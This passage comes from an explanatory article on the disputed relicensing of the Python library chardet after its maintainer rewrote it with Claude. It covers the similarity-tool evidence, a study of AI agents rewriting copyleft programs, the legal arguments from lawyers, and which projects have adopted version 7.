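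He wrote nearly all of the first three files in the table, so he could license that material as he liked. The serious case is `universaldetector.py`, which controls the system of probers that Pilgrim took from Mozilla. All 567 lines were in Claude's input while it generated code, but Claude had finished the detection engine two days earlier. In this session it only made the old parameters work with the engine. Anything copied from the file should therefore be in the compatibility code, not in the engine.

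According to the log, Claude never opened the files containing the individual probers, the state machines or the character frequency tables. Blanchard has published the full transcripts, so others can check this.

### A pipeline in place of the probers

The old detector ran its probers in parallel and chose the one with the highest confidence. Version 7 runs 12 steps in a fixed order, and each step either returns an answer or passes a shorter list of candidates to the next.

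The program first looks for a byte order mark and other obvious signs, such as an encoding declared in the page. It then checks for plain ASCII and UTF-8. If neither fits, it tries to decode the text in each remaining encoding with Python's own decoders and drops the encodings that fail. The old version used Mozilla's state tables for this. The program then checks the multi-byte encodings more closely and ranks the remaining candidates by their statistics.

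For the ranking, it counts pairs of neighbouring bytes and compares the counts with a stored model for each language and encoding. The measure is called cosine similarity:

similarity = Σ(t × m) ÷ (√Σt² × √Σm²)

Here t is the weighted count of one byte pair in the text, m is the model's value for the same pair, and the sums run over all 256 × 256 = 65,536 possible pairs. The result is 1 if the text and the model have the same pairs in the same proportions, and 0 if they have no pairs in common. Pairs that help tell encodings apart get more weight. The old single-byte probers used pairs among 64 common characters and sorted them into four classes, from "negative" to "positive".

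According to the chardet changelog, the new models come from CulturaX, a large multilingual collection of text. The old frequency tables are therefore gone, and it no longer matters whether anyone owned them.

Version 7 still follows Li and Momoi's general approach, but copyright doesn't protect that approach. Other independent detectors, such as Google's Compact Encoding Detector, use it too.

### What similarity tools can establish

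Blanchard compared the old and new code with three tools. The first, `git blame`, attributed all 3,931 lines of version 7.0.0 to him and none to Pilgrim, even when it searched for code copied from other files. This is weak evidence, because the same command had missed everything that version 1.0 took from Netscape.

The plagiarism detector JPlag is more useful. It turns each program into a series of tokens representing elements such as assignments and function calls, then looks for matching runs. Between versions 6.0.0 and 7.0.0, it found an average similarity of 0.04% and a maximum of 1.30%.

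The average similarity is almost meaningless here. JPlag divides twice the number of matching tokens by the combined length of both programs, and version 6.0.0 had about 293,000 lines, most of them automatically generated language models. Versions 5.2.0 and 6.0.0 share much of their detection code, yet their average similarity is only 3.3%. By the same calculation, if every line of version 7 had been copied from 6.0.0, the average would still have been about 3%.

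The maximum measures the matches as a share of the shorter program, so the size of 6.0.0 can't hide copying. The 1.30% consists of three matches totalling 47 tokens, and none of them is evidence of copying. One is between two blocks of import statements, and another is between two pieces of standard code for a command-line tool. In the third, JPlag matched a list of language codes with a series of variables set to false.

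Copydetect, the third tool, compares individual files. It found a 10% overlap between `universaldetector.py` and its replacement. Part of this comes from the public API, which Blanchard kept on purpose. Both files also count null bytes to recognise UTF-16 and UTF-32, and have a table that replaces some encoding names with broader ones, such as ASCII with Windows-1252. Blanchard calls the table a set of facts, which is debatable because somebody had to decide that ASCII text should count as Windows-1252. But he could probably relicense the table anyway, because it appears to belong to a feature that the changelog credits to him in version 5.1.0.

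#### An experiment with 54 rewrites

Low scores like these can also come from a rewrite made with the old code at hand, as Moumoula, Nikiema and colleagues (2026) showed in *A Low Similarity Score Does Not Show Independence after Source-Conditioned Repository Rewriting*. They gave three coding agents complete copies of six copyleft Python programs and asked for new versions with a different architecture. Each agent rewrote each program three times, for a total of 54 rewrites.

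JPlag gave 42 of the 54 rewrites a similarity to their originals below 25%, and 34 of those 42 also passed tests that compared their behaviour with the original's. Rewrites of unrelated programs scored up to 10.5% when compared with each other, and 22 of the 54 rewrites scored no higher than that against their own originals. An agent can therefore work directly from the old code and still produce a program that JPlag can't distinguish from an unrelated one.

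The scores also varied widely between attempts. Claude rewrote Algo, a tool for setting up private networks, three times from the same prompt, and the results scored 48.2%, 2.2% and 38.7%. A developer could repeat a rewrite until the score was low and publish only that version, so Moumoula and colleagues consider records of the process, such as prompts and logs, better evidence than the score. Blanchard has published such records.

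His maximum of 1.30% is below the lowest score for any rewrite in the experiment, which was 1.8%. This helps him only a little, because both figures are well within the range for unrelated programs.

The experiment also suggests that small overlaps are weak evidence of copying. For each of the six programs, one of the researchers wrote a version without copying from the original. On average, these independent versions used 54% of the originals' outside libraries, the same share as the agents' rewrites. They also contained slightly more of the originals' distinctive details, such as strings and function names, than the rewrites did. Any program for the same task will need many of the same things. The comparison is rough, with only one independent version per program, but it supports Blanchard's view that shared encoding names prove little.

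A high JPlag score would have been strong evidence against Blanchard. The low score rules out large-scale copying of the code's text, but it doesn't show whether version 7 kept the old design. The comparison of the pipeline with the probers is better evidence on that point.

### Pilgrim's objection

On 4 March, two days after the release, Pilgrim opened an issue on chardet's GitHub page under the title "No right to relicense this project". He thanked the maintainers for their work and then gave three reasons why the LGPL still applied:

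- Anyone who modifies LGPL code has to release the result under the LGPL.
- It made no difference that the maintainers called version 7 a complete rewrite, because they had had "ample exposure" to the old code and had not used a clean room.
- Using a "fancy code generator" gave them no additional rights.

The rule about modified code applies only if version 7 is a modification, which is disputed. Pilgrim was right that Claude gave Blanchard no new rights, but Blanchard didn't need any if the new code was independent of the old.

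The argument about exposure is the most serious. When there is no direct proof of copying, an American court usually asks whether the defendant had access to the older work and whether the two works are substantially similar. For software, it applies the *Altai* filter before comparing them. Blanchard's years as maintainer prove access but not similarity.

A clean room helps a defendant because it is evidence that the programmers had no access to the original code. The law doesn't require one, and a developer who works without one loses only that evidence. Blanchard cites *Sony v. Connectix* (2000), a case about a program that let people play PlayStation games on a computer. Connectix had copied Sony's built-in console software while developing the program, but the finished product contained none of Sony's code. A federal appeals court found that the copying was fair use.

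The precedent doesn't fit perfectly, because Connectix had to copy Sony's software to find out how it worked, whereas Claude could have learned most of what it needed to know about chardet's parameters from the published documentation. But if version 7 contains no protected material from `universaldetector.py`, a court would have little reason to treat it as a derivative work just because Claude read the file.

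Blanchard has a stronger precedent for keeping the public API. In *Google v. Oracle* (2021), the US Supreme Court ruled that Google made fair use of about 11,500 lines of Java declarations, which it had copied so that programmers could keep using familiar commands. Chardet's public API is far smaller.

### Fontana's and Meeker's replies

Richard Fontana, a Red Hat lawyer who co-wrote version 3 of the LGPL, responded to the dispute in two places. One was a thread on Fedora's legal mailing list that Beasley (2026), who maintains Fedora's chardet package, started on 5 March. Two weeks later, Fontana wrote there that he was not persuaded that version 7 was a copy or derivative work.

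Fontana went further in a statement that Willison (2026) reprinted on 27 March. He said that, as far as he knew, nobody, including Pilgrim, had identified any copyrightable material in 7.0.0 that came from earlier versions, or had offered another workable theory of how 7.0.0 broke the licence. He added that he was not giving legal advice.

This is a good answer to Pilgrim, who had described how the maintainers worked but had not pointed to anything in the new code. In an American lawsuit, Pilgrim would have to show what Blanchard had copied.

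Meeker, who also specialises in open-source licensing, thinks Fontana's analysis is probably right. She calls the rewrite one of the more conscientious clean-room efforts she has seen. In her view, an AI model can help by acting as a neutral party between the person who writes the specification and the new code. This argument is less convincing for chardet, because Claude had already been trained on the old code. But her main conclusion doesn't depend on the argument, since a court would still have to find protected material in version 7.

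Blanchard could still have a problem, because a program can score close to zero on a similarity test and keep the old design, as in Corbet's example of a chardet translated into Lisp. Chan-jo Jun, a German lawyer whom Blanchard quotes, also thinks the comparison should be about architecture. By Blanchard's account, Jun accepts that relicensing could be legal if the architecture is really new.

Version 7 does well on this test because it has neither the probers nor their way of reporting confidence, both of which a translator would have kept, as Pilgrim did in 2006. Someone might still find a smaller piece of protected structure in the new code, and courts outside the United States may apply different tests.

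### The complaint about the name

Many people minded the rewrite less than its release as the next version of chardet. Kladaric argues that independent code "deserves an independent identity" and that Blanchard kept the name because it carried years of trust. Corbet thought that a new package with the same functions, called something like "detectchar", would have surprised far fewer people.

Blanchard agrees that a new name would have avoided most of the controversy. He kept the old name so that chardet's users would get the faster version automatically. If he had released a new package, he would have had to show warnings to everyone who installed the old one, and some projects would never have switched.

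Keeping the name chardet doesn't directly affect whether the LGPL applies to the rewrite, because a program's name doesn't determine whether it is a derivative work. Meeker treats the name as a trademark matter and suggests that Blanchard may effectively control it after maintaining the project for so long.

The complaint is also fair because developers who let pip install the newest version received a program with a disputed licence without choosing it. They had accepted chardet under the LGPL, and some now had to decide whether to trust the new terms. A separate package would have let them choose whether to switch to the rewrite.

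### From MIT to 0BSD

On the Fedora list, Fontana also questioned whether Blanchard could use the MIT licence for code that Claude had written almost entirely. Only a copyright owner can enforce that licence's requirement to keep a notice. FSFE's *Copyrightability of LLM-generated code* (2026) sets out the general rule that only a natural person can be an author, and lists the United Kingdom and Ireland as exceptions. Under that rule, parts of version 7 may have no copyright owner.

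Blanchard switched to 0BSD five days after Fontana raised the point. Because 0BSD has no conditions, it makes little difference to users whether anyone owns the code.

The switch to 0BSD doesn't resolve Pilgrim's objection. If version 7 contained protected material from Mozilla or Pilgrim, Blanchard couldn't release it under either 0BSD or MIT. Meeker calls the question of AI authorship a red herring in this dispute.

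### Who has accepted version 7?

Pip installs version 7 by default, and requests accepts it as an optional detector. Other projects have been more cautious. Charset_normalizer describes chardet's licence as disputed. Binaryornot, a library that distinguishes text files from binary ones, has dropped chardet, and so has Cookiecutter, a tool that creates projects from templates.

Airflow's developers decided to wait. If the new licence proves valid, they could use chardet again in place of charset_normalizer, but they have no urgent reason to switch because requests now works without chardet.

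Linux distributions have mostly stayed with version 6. Beasley wrote in March that he could keep Fedora on 6.0.0 for quite a while. Fedora's package list still has 6.0.0.post1 for both Fedora 45 and the development branch. Ubuntu takes chardet unchanged from Debian, as a participant explains in *Request to update Chardet to v7 for 26.04*, so it would normally get version 7 only after Debian accepts it.

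Yocto, a project for building Linux systems for devices, has rejected version 7 more than once. In May 2026 its developer Alexander Kanavin restricted automatic update checks to the 6.x versions, noting that Debian and Fedora were "steering clear of 7.x". In July, Anavi (2026) proposed upgrading to 7.4.3 in *python3-chardet*, without realising how controversial the licence was. Another developer replied that the situation didn't seem to have changed since the last refusal, and the project rejected the patch.

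Version 6 still works and its licence is clear, so the distributions' packagers can easily avoid the legal risk of version 7. Their decisions therefore don't show that they consider version 7 unlawful. By staying on version 6, they miss later improvements, including a fix in 7.4.3 for a crash caused by a null byte in a page's encoding declaration.

A company that wants the new version can also protect itself by following the LGPL's conditions when it distributes chardet, which 0BSD allows and which takes little work for an ordinary Python package. If a court later found that version 7 was a derivative work, the company would already have been following the terms Pilgrim says apply.

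The rewrite has not formally brought chardet any closer to inclusion in Python's standard library, which was Blanchard's original goal. Chardet was still a separate package in October 2026. The Python Software Foundation's rules for contributions are based on the assumption that Blanchard owns the copyright, but it is uncertain whether he owns it for code that Claude wrote.

No lawsuit had begun by June 2026, according to *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026). Corbet had expected the new licence to stand unless Pilgrim hired lawyers to challenge it, which would be expensive and might fail. The Software Freedom Conservancy plans to publish an analysis of the case, led by Bradley Kuhn. He warned that the analysis would take a long time and advised commercial users of chardet to call a lawyer in the meantime.
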